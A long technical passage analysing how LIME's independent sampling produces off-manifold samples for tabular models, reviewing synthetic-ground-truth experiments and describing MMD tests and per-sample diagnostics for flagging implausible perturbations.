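For the table with five pairs of columns correlated at 0.95, α was 0.96 for an instance at the mean, so slopes at plausible inputs get only 4 per cent of the weight in the average. But if the average slope is the same for plausible and off-manifold inputs, α cancels and the off-manifold samples do not change the result.

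A globally linear model has the same slopes everywhere, so this condition always holds. But the data must also vary enough in every direction to determine those slopes. With two identical columns they did not, and the importances were arbitrary even though the model was linear. In a linear regression, a correlation of 0.9 between two features makes the standard errors of their coefficients 2.3 times as large as they would be without correlation, which a few thousand rows easily make up for. At a correlation of 0.999, the standard errors are 22 times as large.

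A simulation by Hooker and Mentch fits this account. Their target was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise, with two features correlated at 0.9. They trained linear models, random forests and neural networks on 2,000 rows and measured importance by shuffling columns. The linear models ranked the features correctly. The forests and networks ranked the correlated pair above three other features with the same true coefficient. Shuffling creates the same kind of impossible rows as LIME, though the simulation did not test LIME itself.

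Additive models, which sum a separate curve for each feature, are also fairly safe. In the default mode, the importance of age depends only on the age curve, so it isn't affected when LIME pairs ages with impossible amounts of schooling. As with linear models, the data must be varied enough to distinguish the curves.

Independent sampling has an advantage. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that the default mode gives zero importance, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that f ignores, and their proof relies on the columns being independent.

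LIME can give a poor explanation even when its samples are harmless. For a linear model, the default importance of a feature is its true slope times the gap between the instance's bin and the average of the other bins. Garreau and von Luxburg found that, for an instance in the middle of evenly spread data, switching from four bins to five made every importance almost zero.

### How different models fill the gaps

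When the slopes off the data differ, the type of model largely determines how. The table with two identical columns is convenient for comparing model types, because a correct model only has to satisfy f = x₁ on the line x₁ = x₂. The importances below follow from the formulas above, for LIME's Gaussian modes and an instance near the mean.

| Black-box model | What it does off the line | Importances of x₁ and x₂ |
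|---|---|---|
| Linear, with a ridge penalty | continues the same plane | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Single decision tree | follows whichever column it split on | anything from 1 and 0 to 0 and 1 |
| Nearest neighbours | copies the closest real rows | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Gaussian process | returns towards its prior mean | equal, below 0.5 each |
| ReLU network | continues in linear pieces | depends on the starting weights |

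Splitting on a column improves a tree exactly as much as splitting on its copy, so the software's tie-breaking rule determines which one gets the credit. A forest that uses random subsets of columns will spread the credit more evenly.

Forests can also depend on an irrelevant feature away from the data, even when that feature is not an exact copy of a relevant one. Hooker and Mentch trained forests on 200 points with two features correlated at 0.9, where the target was x₁ plus noise and x₂ had no effect. The forest's output depended almost entirely on x₁ among the data, but on both features in the empty corners of the feature space.

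A leaf that covers an empty corner must get its prediction from real rows elsewhere. In the corner where x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, some trees extend a leaf from the data near (1, 1) and predict about 1, while others extend one from the data near (0, 0) and predict about 0. The correct answer is 1, but the forest averages the trees and returns something lower. A LIME surrogate fitted over the whole square would therefore give x₂ some of the importance that belongs to x₁.

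In the same experiment, Hooker and Mentch trained 100 neural networks, and their predictions disagreed more and more as the inputs moved away from the data. Retraining a network and explaining it again may therefore show that an importance score is arbitrary. The same check could be misleading for forests, because they tend to make the same error every time.

ReLU networks are the best understood. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) showed that outside the training range their predictions quickly become linear along any direction from the origin, and that the networks extrapolate linear relationships well. Reviewing this work in *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) point out that the second result requires sufficiently diverse training data, a requirement that data with two identical columns fail. They also caution against extending the theory to other units.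 A single GELU unit, a smooth relative of the ReLU, levels off on one side, but a network of them diverged on both.

Most of this theory concerns inputs far outside the data, whereas LIME's samples mostly fall in gaps and corners within the columns' usual ranges. These samples can still be far from the data relative to its spread. At a correlation of 0.95, a sample one standard deviation off the ridge is 4.5 times as far from it as a typical real row.

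A nearest-neighbour model does not extrapolate a trend. For a point off the line, it finds the closest real row, where both columns contain the average of the point's two values, so each column gets half the credit. But if the second column records the temperature in tenths of a degree and nobody rescales it, that column dominates the distance and gets 99 per cent of the credit.

A Gaussian process predicts from the training rows through a function that measures how similar two inputs are, and it also returns an uncertainty. Far from the data, its prediction approaches a preset value, the prior mean, as *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees* (2026) describes. With the most common similarity function and a prior mean of zero, its output off the line x₁ = x₂ is the output at the closest point on the line times

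exp(−v²/(2ℓ²))

where v is the distance from the line and ℓ is the distance over which similarity fades. The two columns get equal importances, but the fading makes both too small. With ℓ equal to one standard deviation and LIME's default kernel, they are about 0.40 each instead of 0.5. The model's uncertainty rises in just the places where its output is undefined, but LIME records only the prediction and throws this warning away.

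TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions for new tables, seems to behave similarly. *TabPFN* (2025) compared it visually with Gaussian process regression and found the two alike, with subtle differences. TabPFN also had the lowest error on two real datasets when the test rows came from a different mix than the training rows. But those test rows were resampled from real ones, so they contained no impossible combinations. The low error therefore does not show what the model returns for the rows LIME generates.

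## Experiments in which the right explanation is known

A model trained on real tabular data has no simple formula behind it, so nobody can say which feature importances LIME should return. Researchers therefore choose a rule that links the features to the target, generate data that follows it, train a model on that data, and compare LIME's explanation with what the rule implies.

In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) distinguish the features that determine the target from the features that drive the model's output. They judge explanations by the features that drive the output, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Several of the tests below instead judge explanations by the rule that determines the target, which makes it hard to tell LIME's errors from the model's.

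### A network trained on a spiral

Botari, Hvilshøj and colleagues (2020), in *MeLIME*, scattered 10,000 points along a spiral. Each point has an angle θ and the coordinates

x₁ = θ cos θ and x₂ = θ sin θ

plus random noise of about 0.1 in each direction. The target is the length of the spiral from its centre to the point:

y = ½[θ√(1 + θ²) + sinh⁻¹ θ]

A neural network trained on 80 per cent of the points reached an R² of 0.999 and a mean squared error of 0.011 on the rest. The noise alone moves a point about 0.1 along the curve, which adds about 0.01 to the squared error, so the network was almost as accurate as any model could be. But all the test points were on the spiral too, so these scores don't measure its accuracy elsewhere.

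Botari and colleagues then explained the prediction at (0, 8). The spiral runs almost horizontally there, so they expected x₁ to rank first, with the length falling as x₁ rises. LIME ranked x₂ first. They also tried a sampler that draws new points near the real points closest to the instance, and this ranked x₁ first with the correct sign. They attributed LIME's error to Gaussian samples that land off the spiral.

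The formula gives the answer they expected. The nearest point on the curve has θ = 5π/2, or 7.85. As θ increases from there, the length grows by 7.92 per unit of θ, while x₁ falls by 7.85 and x₂ rises by only 1. So the length falls by about 1.0 for each unit increase in x₁ along the curve. Because noise gives the spiral a little thickness, the data also determine the effect of a very small step in x₂ alone, which is about 0.1 per unit.

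LIME's answer makes sense once the samples reach the next arm. Directly below the instance, the spiral crosses the vertical axis again at x₂ = 1.57, which is 6.3 units away. The length there is 2.1, compared with 32.5 on the instance's arm. No data lie between the two arms, so training doesn't determine the network's output at any particular point there. But the output is continuous, so it must climb from about 2 to about 32 across the gap, with an average slope in x₂ of 4.8 regardless of its values in between.

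In the Gaussian modes, the importance LIME gives a feature is an average slope over the samples it draws, which are spread widely enough to cover much of the gap. If the angles are evenly spread and the spiral is only just long enough to reach the instance, the standard deviation of x₂ is about 3.2. For samples centred on the instance, the default kernel reduces this to about 2.4, which is still 24 times the noise.

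Retraining the network would therefore not remove the error. Another network might fill the gap differently, but if it fits both arms, its average slope between them will be the same. With two identical columns, by contrast, training did not fix the slopes themselves.

The replacement sampler stays on the spiral and also stays close to the instance, so the experiment does not show which property fixed the explanation. Fitting a straight-line surrogate to equally weighted points on the curve can separate the two. Botari and colleagues do not state the range of angles, so this calculation assumes that θ is spread evenly from 0 to 3π.

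| What the slopes describe | x₁ | x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| The spiral close to (0, 8) | −1.0 | 0.1 |
| A vertical crossing of the gap | – | 4.8 |
| The whole spiral, with no samples off it | −0.4 | 1.9 |

In the last row, x₂ ranks first again, although every sample is on the curve. Here the samples have to be near the instance as well as on the curve.

### Loan applicants and a coin toss

In the spiral experiment, the network chose its own outputs in the gap. Upadhyay, Isahagian and colleagues (2021), in *Extending LIME for Business Process Automation*, instead built a model whose behaviour away from the data they controlled. They simulated 10,000 loan applicants with two scores, credit and risk, which had a correlation of −0.9. Their rule approves an applicant when

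|credit| + |risk| < 1

which is a diamond around the average applicant. (As a lending policy this is odd, since it refuses the best applicants along with the worst.) The model follows the rule wherever the density of real applicants is at least 0.01. Everywhere else it tosses a fair coin.

If both scores have a variance of 1, fewer than 3 per cent of real applicants fall in the coin-toss region. LIME's global Gaussian sampler, which ignores the correlation, would put about 42 per cent of its samples there. Upadhyay and colleagues compared LIME's standard sampling with a version that follows a business rule, which is their term for anything an expert knows about which combinations can occur. In this simulation the expert knows the full distribution, so the rule-based sampler draws from it.

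The one explanation they gave in full is for an applicant with a credit score of 0.41 and a risk score of −0.51, just inside the diamond. The nearest edge is the line 1 − credit + risk = 0, so they took the correct coefficients to be −1 for credit and 1 for risk. LIME returned −0.66 and 0.69. The signs are right and the two features get nearly equal weight, as they should, but each coefficient is about a third too small in magnitude.

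Over 100 trials with 1,000 samples each, they measured the average absolute gap between LIME's coefficients and the correct ones.

| Sampler | Gap for credit | Gap for risk |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.95 ± 1.01 | 0.99 ± 1.03 |
| Rule-based | 0.76 ± 0.72 | 0.78 ± 0.80 |

The rule-based sampler reduced the gap by about a fifth. Upadhyay and colleagues conclude that it gives more accurate explanations, but their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations over the trials, each improvement is only about one and a half standard errors.

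The measure is also questionable because the edge of the diamond determines the ratio of the coefficients but not their size. For example, 1 − credit + risk = 0 and 2 − 2·credit + 2·risk = 0 describe the same line. A surrogate with the correct ratio can therefore still get a poor score. Because the correct values are −1 and 1, an explanation that gave both features zero importance would have a gap of 1. Standard LIME's average gap was barely smaller, and the rule-based version still had three quarters of the gap.

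Much of what remains probably arises because the rule-based sampler draws applicants from the whole population, not just from the neighbourhood of the person whose prediction is being explained. Along the ridge of real applicants, the model refuses those at both ends and approves those in the middle. A straight line cannot fit this pattern, and the effects of the two ends partly cancel.

The coin tosses average one half wherever they occur, so they mostly add noise and flatten the surrogate. In the spiral, by contrast, the network's output rose in a definite direction across the gap, which reversed the ranking.

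### Errors with no impossible samples

So far we have mixed two kinds of error. Off-manifold error comes from samples that real data would never contain, while non-local error comes from plausible samples that are too far from the instance, where the model behaves differently. A test of non-local error alone needs independent features, because then every combination LIME makes is a possible row.

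*Regional Explanations* includes such a test. Its simplest model has six independent features, each spread evenly between −1 and 1:

f = x₁ + x₂ if x₆ ≤ 0, and f = x₃ + x₄ if x₆ > 0

For an instance with a negative x₆, only x₁ and x₂ enter the sum. The test leaves out x₆, which arguably matters everywhere, and checks whether LIME's top two features among the others are the right ones. LIME ran with its default settings, and the black-box model was the formula itself, so all of its outputs were defined.

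Over 50 runs, an average of 53 per cent of LIME's top features were correct and 47 per cent were irrelevant to the prediction. Picking two of the first four features at random would be right half the time. LIME also gave irrelevant features an average of 12 per cent of the total importance each.

The default kernel explains much of this. With six features, a sample outside the instance's quartile of x₆ still gets 86 per cent of the weight of one inside it, if the two match on everything else, so only 52 per cent of the total weight goes to samples on the instance's side of zero. The surrogate therefore fits an almost even blend of the two formulas, and sampling noise can easily hide the small difference between 52 and 48 per cent.

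Narrowing the kernel helps here. Halving its width raises the share on the correct side to 58 per cent, and quartering it raises the share to 85 per cent. For the two identical columns, narrowing the kernel made the error worse, so the same adjustment can reduce a non-local error and worsen an off-manifold one.

*Regional Explanations* also applied LIME to a random forest trained on real data, the German credit dataset. Halving the kernel width changed the sign of 20 per cent of the coefficients. This shows that the choice of neighbourhood matters a great deal, but it does not show which set of coefficients was better or whether impossible samples contributed to the change.

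LIME scored lower on more complicated formulas. With squares and square roots in the sum, 43 per cent of its top features were correct, and with products of features, 44 per cent were. Products are hard for LIME because the effect of x₁ in x₁·x₂ has the sign of x₂. When LIME averages over positive and negative values of x₂, the effects of x₁ nearly cancel, even if x₁ has a large effect at the instance being explained.

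The artifacts in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* are also non-local errors, in which LIME credits a feature although the model is flat around the instance. In the paper's decision-tree example, the training data filled a box evenly, with no empty corners.

A more recent test points the same way. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used a grid of three features, each running from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and trained a network to classify the points with the rule

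0.5 sin(πx₁/2) + 0.25 sin(πx₂/2) + 0.125 sin(πx₃/2) > 0.6

In one experiment, a feature's true importance was defined as the change in the network's output when that feature drops by one step. Such a drop always leads to another point on the grid, so the true importance does not depend on undefined outputs. Each method's score was the overlap between its estimated importances and the true ones, with 1 as a perfect match. LIME came last of six methods with 0.56, and the network's gradient came first with 0.98.

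This version of LIME replaced features with zero instead of using any of the table samplers in the Python package. Zero is one of the grid's values, so the samples also stayed on the grid, and the low score cannot come from impossible combinations. It more likely reflects the difference between a step of 0.01 and a jump to zero. The gradient had an advantage because it measures the effect of a very small step, which is nearly how the test defines importance.

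### Tests with correlated features

If off-manifold samples harm LIME, its explanations should get worse as features become more correlated. Two studies from 2025 varied the correlation while keeping the rule fixed.

Liang, Rewolinski and colleagues (2025), in *Local MDI+*, generated 250 rows with 100 features. They gave every pair of the first 50 features the same correlation, which they varied from 0.5 to 0.99, and made the other 50 features independent noise. Only six of the correlated features affected the target, and together they explained 10 per cent of its variance. They then trained random forests and compared how four explanation methods ranked the features, averaging over 50 runs. When the correlation was strong, LIME ranked the independent noise features above the six that affected the target.

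The forests may be responsible for this result, so it is weaker evidence against LIME's sampler than it seems. At a correlation of 0.99, a forest trained on 250 noisy rows can hardly distinguish the six useful features from the 44 that resemble them, so it spreads its splits over all fifty. It can still split on each independent feature by chance. The forest may therefore have relied more on a typical noise feature than on a typical useful one, in which case LIME ranked the features correctly for the model and its ranking was wrong only about the data.

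Results from the other methods support this reading. TreeSHAP, which computes Shapley values from the structure of the trees, made the same mistake. So did Local MDI, which adds up how much each split along an instance's path improved the fit to the training data. Local MDI uses no perturbed samples, so off-manifold queries cannot explain its error. Only Liang and colleagues' method, which refits the trees as a penalised regression, ranked the useful features first at every correlation.

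Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data*, tested six methods on 24 datasets, each with two features whose correlation was 0, 0.1, 0.9 or 1. Both features determined the target in half of the datasets, and only x₁ did in the other half. The researchers flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels in each dataset. Correlation and label noise affected LIME and one other method least, which seems to contradict the idea that correlation harms LIME.

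But this steadiness is expected, because LIME's sampler ignores correlation. If two datasets have the same column statistics and lead to the same tree, LIME gives the same importances whatever the correlation, apart from sampling noise, and would do so even if most of its samples were impossible. The result shows that LIME is insensitive to correlation, but it doesn't show that LIME's explanations are accurate when features are correlated.

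Ayad and colleagues also found that LIME gave too much importance to x₂ when only x₁ determined the target. This is puzzling for the trees trained on clean labels. They never split on x₂, and LIME's default mode gives no importance to features the model ignores. The flipped labels may partly explain the result, because with half the labels flipped there was nothing left to learn, and the trees did split on x₂.

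Their definition of the correct explanation adds to the difficulty. When x₂ had no direct effect, they still set its true importance equal to its correlation with x₁, reasoning that it influences the target indirectly. At a correlation of 1, this gives both features full importance, but the decision tree used only x₁, so a method that described the tree perfectly would be marked wrong on x₂.

In this study, every forest trained on clean labels with x₁ as the only cause predicted perfectly. Yet x₂'s share of the forest's built-in importance rose from 16 per cent at a correlation of zero to 39 per cent at 0.9 and 51 per cent at 1. An explanation that assigns more importance to x₂ as the correlation rises may simply be describing a change in the forest itself.

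### From artificial data to real tables

The designer of an artificial test chooses how badly the model behaves away from the data. Upadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that they chose coin tosses as an extreme case, and that real models may behave randomly or systematically on impossible inputs, with more or less effect on the explanation. Their simulation shows that undefined outputs can weaken LIME's coefficients, and the spiral shows that samples in an empty gap can reverse a ranking. Neither helps to estimate how often these problems occur in practice, which depends on how real columns are correlated and how real models behave where there is no data.

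LIME's score can depend as much on how the correct answer is defined as on the data. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) tested LIME on the same kind of sine rule that Miró-Nicolau and colleagues used, but with four features instead of three and ensembles of trees instead of a network. LIME scored about 0.99 for correctness. The correct importances were 4, 2, 1 and 0 for every row. LIME's default neighbourhood covers most of the table, so it is much better suited to finding an overall ranking than the effect of one small step. On two other artificial datasets in the same study, where the first two features should have tied for first place, LIME scored about 0.00 and 0.26.

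Results on real tabular data are less striking, and the right explanation is not known. Botari and colleagues also explained a random forest trained on the iris dataset, which classifies flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals. They expected the petal measurements to matter most for a flower on the border between two species, and LIME's explanation was close to this. LIME's surrogate differed from the forest's prediction by about 0.12, while surrogates fitted with their own samplers differed by at most 0.04.

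Liang and colleagues ran a larger comparison on 12 real datasets. For each row, they kept only the features that a method ranked highest, replaced the others with their averages, retrained a forest and measured its accuracy on unaltered test data. When they kept 10 per cent of the features, LIME had an average rank of 2.17 among four methods, ahead of TreeSHAP at 2.83 and behind their own method at 1.25. LIME's top features were therefore often useful for prediction, even in tables with naturally correlated columns. But the retrained forest may use those features differently from the original forest, so a good score does not prove that LIME described the original correctly.

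## Statistical tests on LIME's samples and how to run them

Even when nobody knows the right explanation, a user can check whether LIME's samples resemble the data. This is a two-sample problem, in which statisticians test whether two sets of points could have come from the same distribution. Researchers have run such tests on LIME since 2019, mostly on text and images. Anyone with the training data can run similar tests on a single explanation, then check whether the suspicious samples changed it.

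### Maximum mean discrepancy

LIME's default sampler reproduces each column of the training data fairly closely, so comparing columns one at a time would show little. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole rows. It looks for a function of the row whose average differs as much as possible between the two sets. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as

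MMD(P, Q) = sup over h in H of ( E_P[h(x)] − E_Q[h(y)] )

Here P is the distribution of real rows, Q is the distribution of LIME's samples, H is a family of smooth functions, and "sup" means the largest value the difference can reach. When two columns record the same temperature, a function that is high when they agree would have a higher average on real rows than on LIME's samples.

For suitable families H, the answer depends only on how similar pairs of points are:

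MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2·E[k(x, y)]

The points x and x′ are independent real rows, y and y′ are independent samples, and k is a similarity function, usually exp(−‖a − b‖²/(2ℓ²)). Statisticians call k a kernel, but it is unrelated to LIME's kernel weight. MMD is large when points resemble others from their own set more than points from the other set. *A fast and effective kernel two-sample test for large-scale data* (2021) describes a common choice for the width ℓ, the median distance between all pairs of points.

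An MMD estimated from finite samples is rarely exactly zero, even if the two distributions are the same, so the test needs a threshold. With m points in each set and k between 0 and 1, one threshold from Gretton and colleagues rejects equality at the 5 per cent level when the estimated MMD exceeds

√(2/m) · (1 + √(2 ln 20)) ≈ 3.45 · √(2/m)

For 5,000 points this is 0.07. The threshold holds for any pair of distributions, which makes it conservative.

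A permutation test is usually more sensitive. It pools the two sets, shuffles the labels that mark which set each point came from, and recomputes the MMD. If the distributions are the same, the original labels are no more special than the shuffled ones. *Modelling phylogeny in 16S rRNA gene sequencing datasets using string-based kernels* (2022) gives the p-value as

p = (1 + number of shuffles with an MMD at least as large as the original) / (1 + number of shuffles)

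The usual number of shuffles is 100 to 1,000, according to *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022). The raw MMD is harder to interpret than the p-value because squared MMDs from different similarity functions are not comparable (*Bellman Contraction under MMD*, 2026).

For two standard normal features with a correlation of 0.95, the MMD between the data and LIME's global Gaussian sampler is 0.25 with ℓ = 1, far above the threshold for 5,000 points. At a correlation of 0.5, the MMD is 0.10. This is still above the threshold, although only about 4 per cent of the samples fall outside the ellipse that holds 99 per cent of real data. With thousands of points, the test can therefore reject even when nearly all the samples are plausible.

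### Documents and photographs

Rahnama and Boström (2019), in *A study of data and label shift in the LIME framework*, used MMD to test LIME on two tasks from the original LIME paper. For the first, they trained a support vector machine on 1,079 newsgroup posts to distinguish posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, then explained its predictions for 717 other posts. For each of these, they compared n of LIME's samples with the n most similar training posts, and compared the model's outputs on the two sets.

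| Samples per post (n) | Posts whose samples differed from real neighbours | Posts whose model outputs differed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 29% |
| 10 | 99% | 47% |
| 20 | 100% | 72% |
| 50 | 100% | 97% |
| 100 | 100% | 99.9% |
| 200 | 100% | 100% |

The second task was to explain the predictions of Inception V3, an image classifier, on photographs from ImageNet. Searching all of ImageNet for similar photographs would have taken too much computation, so Rahnama and Boström used random photographs of the class that the model predicted. They mention 200 explained photographs in the text, but most of their tables show 188. With five or more samples per photograph, both the inputs and the outputs differed in all 188 cases.

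The shift in outputs matters more than the shift in inputs, because the surrogate learns from the outputs. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) collected a classifier's top label for 100,000 images that LIME had made by greying out parts of 200 photographs. The labels were concentrated in a few classes, such as "jigsaw puzzle" and "maze", because the classifier treated the grey patches as features, which is a form of missingness bias.

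An MMD cannot exceed √2 when k lies between 0 and 1, but Rahnama and Boström report an average MMD for the posts that rises from 5.56 with 20 samples to 87.35 with 500. They interpret the rise as growing divergence, but the published values probably include a factor of n. Dividing the ImageNet values by n gives about 0.13 at nearly every sample size. They also report rejections with only two samples per post, but a permutation test on four points could not produce a p-value below one third, because there are only three ways to split four points into two pairs.

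The rejections also don't show that LIME's samples were impossible. Each sample is a fragment of one post, while the real neighbours are other posts with other words, so the test could tell the two apart even if every fragment read like a natural post. With 500 samples, the neighbours make up nearly half of the training posts, so the comparison is no longer very local.

The study also tested whether shifted samples make for worse explanations. Rahnama and Boström measured fidelity as

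1 / (|f(x) − g(x)| + 1)

which is 1 when the surrogate matches the model exactly. Fidelity was low on average, and lower for photographs than for posts. They found that the shift was negatively correlated with fidelity only in certain cases. The link would be hard to see with this measure anyway, since a surrogate can match the model closely on samples that have no counterpart in the data.

Both tasks remove words or image segments, so the results do not carry over directly to tables.

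### Evidence from tables

In a later summary of the study, Rahnama plotted a small example in which a random forest classified iris flowers from two columns of a table. The plot compared 20 of LIME's samples for one flower with that flower's 20 nearest neighbours in the data. The two sets looked very different. Much of this difference must come from distance, since LIME's default sampler covers the full range of every column and the nearest neighbours are close to the flower by definition. Comparing the samples with the whole training table would test more clearly for impossible combinations of values.

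In *Causality-Aware Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Cinquini and Guidotti (2022) measured the distance from each perturbed sample to the nearest real record. They compared LIME with their own sampler, which follows causal relationships estimated from the data, and with D-LIME, a variant that uses real records instead of artificial samples.

| Dataset | LIME | Causal sampler | D-LIME (real records) |
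|---|---|---|---|
| Banknotes | 0.188 | 0.085 | 0.193 |
| Red wine | 0.234 | 0.092 | 0.207 |
| Image segments | 0.608 | 0.487 | 0.610 |
| Breast tumours | 0.340 | 0.298 | 0.393 |

LIME's samples were farther from the data than the causal sampler's on all four datasets. But the real records in D-LIME were about as far from their nearest neighbours as LIME's samples were, so distance alone doesn't show that a sample is impossible. A distance of 0.188 means little unless we know how far apart real rows normally are. The causal sampler may have scored well partly because it stayed in the dense middle of the data.

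The same study found that LIME produced more outliers than the causal sampler on every dataset. It also trained classifiers to distinguish samples from real data, but their scores are hard to interpret because the study's definition implies that high scores indicate realistic samples, while its results table marks low scores as better.

In *LIME and Sampling*, Sebastian Gruber describes how unrealistic (off-manifold) samples near the instance could distort a surrogate even when its local fit looks good. Gruber expected this problem but did not encounter it, and explained that most common models are well regularised where data are sparse, meaning they don't produce wild outputs there.

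The trials in the chapter could hardly have detected the problem, though. Gruber explained the same prediction up to 100 times, with new random samples each time, and measured how much the importances varied. In the main example, a random forest predicted Boston house prices from 12 numerical columns. The importances varied less with more samples and smoother models, and more as a boosted-tree model overfitted its training data. They were also less stable with the R package's default bins than with its density option, which Gruber used for most of the trials.

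LIME's importances can be stable across runs and still arbitrary, as with the two identical columns. Gruber's chapter concludes that large importances are "very trustworthy", but that is true only in the sense that they vary little between runs.

Regularisation helps in some cases, but a forest can still assign importance to an irrelevant feature without producing extreme outputs. *LIME Pitfalls*, lecture slides from SLDS-LMU in Munich, still lists sampling that ignores correlations between features as one of LIME's problems.

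None of these studies traces a wrong medical, financial or other real decision to LIME's off-manifold samples. Tracing one would be difficult, because an investigator would need to know what the explanation should have been and whether the error changed the decision.

### Why LIME's R² gives no warning

LIME returns a score with each explanation. According to the documentation of LIME, this is the explanation's R², which for weighted samples is

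R² = 1 − Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − g(z′))² / Σ πₓ(z)·(f(z) − f̄)²

where f̄ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. Both sums run over the perturbed samples. The function that fits the surrogate receives those samples, the model's outputs and the distances to the instance, but no real rows. R² therefore measures how close f is to linear on the inputs LIME made. If f is undefined on most of them but happens to continue in a straight line, R² will be high.

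R² can barely change even when the samples are much closer to real data. On the banknote dataset, Cinquini and Guidotti's causal sampler cut the average distance to real records by more than half, but R² only rose from 0.657 to 0.661. R² rose more on the other three datasets, for example from 0.489 to 0.683 on red wine. But each method's R² was measured on its own samples, so a higher value could mean that the new samples were easier to fit, not that the importances were better.

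The documentation page *LIME* for eli5, a Python library with its own version of LIME, warns that a high score may only mean that the generated dataset is "too easy and uniform". In their survey of LIME's faults, Knab and colleagues list meaningless perturbed samples and overly simple surrogates under both locality and fidelity. R² can reveal that a surrogate is too simple, but not that the samples are meaningless.

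Scoring the surrogate on real rows may not be enough to check its feature importances. In the census example, the surrogates for the two decision trees had reversed importances, yet each had an R² of 0.91 on LIME's samples. Both also have an R² of 0.91 on equal numbers of children, adults without a degree and adults with one. When features are correlated, quite different coefficients can produce similar predictions on real data.

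LIME also returns the surrogate's prediction for the instance, which users can compare with f(x). *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier* (2019) made this kind of comparison on LIME's own iris tutorial. In about 20 per cent of explanations, the surrogate's score differed from the random forest's probability by more than 0.4. A gap that large is a good reason to distrust an explanation, but a small one is weak reassurance because it only shows agreement at a single point, while the importances describe what happens when the input changes.

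### Five ways to flag a suspicious sample

MMD produces a single result for a whole set of samples. To identify suspicious samples, a user needs a score for each one. The first four scores below measure how unusual a sample is, and the last measures whether training determined the model's output there.

| Diagnostic | Score for a sample z | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | probability that z came from LIME | depends on the classifier |
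| Nearest neighbour | min over real rows x′ of ‖z − x′‖ | one bad pair of columns can be lost among many |
| Mahalanobis distance | (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ) | misses gaps in curved data |
| Isolation forest | 2^(−E[h(z)]/c) | weak on odd combinations of ordinary values |
| Retrained models | standard deviation of f₁(z), …, f_B(z) | misses errors the models share |

To run a classifier test, the user labels real rows 0 and LIME's samples 1, trains a classifier on part of this mixture and tests it on the rest. The usual summary is the AUROC, the probability that a random LIME sample gets a higher score than a random real row. It is 0.5 if the classifier cannot separate the two and 1 if it separates them perfectly. If the mixture has equal numbers of each and p(z), the predicted probability that z is a LIME sample, is well calibrated, then p(z)/(1 − p(z)) estimates the density of LIME's samples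 at z divided by the density of real rows there.

The classifier must be able to detect relationships between columns. For the pair of normal features with a correlation of 0.95, logistic regression on the raw columns would get an AUROC of 0.5, because LIME matches the mean of each column. Using only the distance from the ridge as the score gives 0.86. A random forest or boosted trees would therefore work better than a linear classifier.

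An attacker can use the same kind of classifier to hide a model's bias from LIME. SLDS-LMU describe a biased model that uses one to recognise LIME's queries and answers them with an unbiased model. A high AUROC therefore also indicates that LIME's queries are easy to recognise.

A nearest-neighbour test measures the distance from a sample to the closest real row. This distance needs a baseline, as D-LIME's results showed. The user can set aside some real rows, measure the distance from each to its closest remaining row, and flag any sample whose distance exceeds nearly all of these. Columns should be on a common scale, or the one with the largest numbers will dominate the distance.

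A single cut-off works poorly when some parts of the data are much denser than others. The local outlier factor corrects for this by dividing the average density around a sample's nearest neighbours by the density around the sample itself. *ACE* (2025), a method that searches for input changes that would alter a prediction, rejects candidates whose factor is above 1.5.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a point is from the mean μ, in units that depend on the covariance matrix Σ of the data. At a correlation of 0.95, the points (1, 1) and (1, −1) have the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are about 1 and 40. The ellipse used earlier to count off-manifold samples is the region where the squared Mahalanobis distance is at most 9.21.

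The distance would fail on the spiral because empty gaps between the arms can be closer to the mean than real points are. When two columns are identical, Σ has no inverse, but adding a small constant to its diagonal fixes this. With a pseudo-inverse, the common substitute, the distance would not reflect any mismatch between the two columns.

An **isolation forest** builds many trees that split the data at random values of random columns. Unusual points usually take few splits to isolate. The score depends on h(z), the number of splits needed to isolate z, and c, the average number for a tree of the same size. For trees built on 256 rows, c is about 10.2, so a sample that takes four splits on average scores 0.76, and one that takes 10.2 scores 0.5. Because each split uses only one column, the forest detects an extreme value, such as an age of 150, more easily than an unlikely combination of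 values, such as a nine-year-old graduate.

In the **retrained-models test**, the user trains B models on the same data with different random seeds, then compares how much their outputs disagree at z with how much they disagree on real rows that none of them trained on. This test comes closest to checking whether an output is undefined. With the two census trees, it would flag only the child graduates.

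Retrained forests can agree and still be wrong because they tend to share their mistakes, but including different types of model helps. A user who can query the black-box model but not retrain it can train other models to a similar accuracy on the same data. These can show where the data allow different predictions, but not what the black-box model does there.

### Finding out whether the flagged samples matter

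An explanation can still be valid when many of the samples are implausible, if the model behaves the same way on them as on real data. The following procedure therefore flags implausible samples and then examines the feature importances.

1. **Record the samples.** LIME passes its perturbed samples to a prediction function that the user supplies. Wrapping this function in a few lines of code that save its input captures every row LIME sends.

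2. **Set the cut-off on real data.** Split the real rows into a reference set and a held-out set. Score the held-out rows and LIME's samples against the reference set, and choose a cut-off that flags 1 per cent of the held-out rows. Real data then provide the baseline for whichever score the user chose.

3. **Compute the flagged share of the kernel weight.** Leaving out the instance itself, this is

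   A = Σ over flagged z of πₓ(z) / Σ over all z of πₓ(z)

If A is near 1 per cent, LIME's samples are about as plausible as real rows. A is 96 per cent for the five correlated pairs discussed earlier.

4. **Refit without the flagged samples.** The package's function explain_instance_with_data accepts samples, outputs and distances, so the user can pass it the remaining rows in the same coded form LIME used. Feature selection should be off in both fits. Once the flagged samples are gone, the remaining columns are correlated, and dropping one column would change the coefficients of the others.

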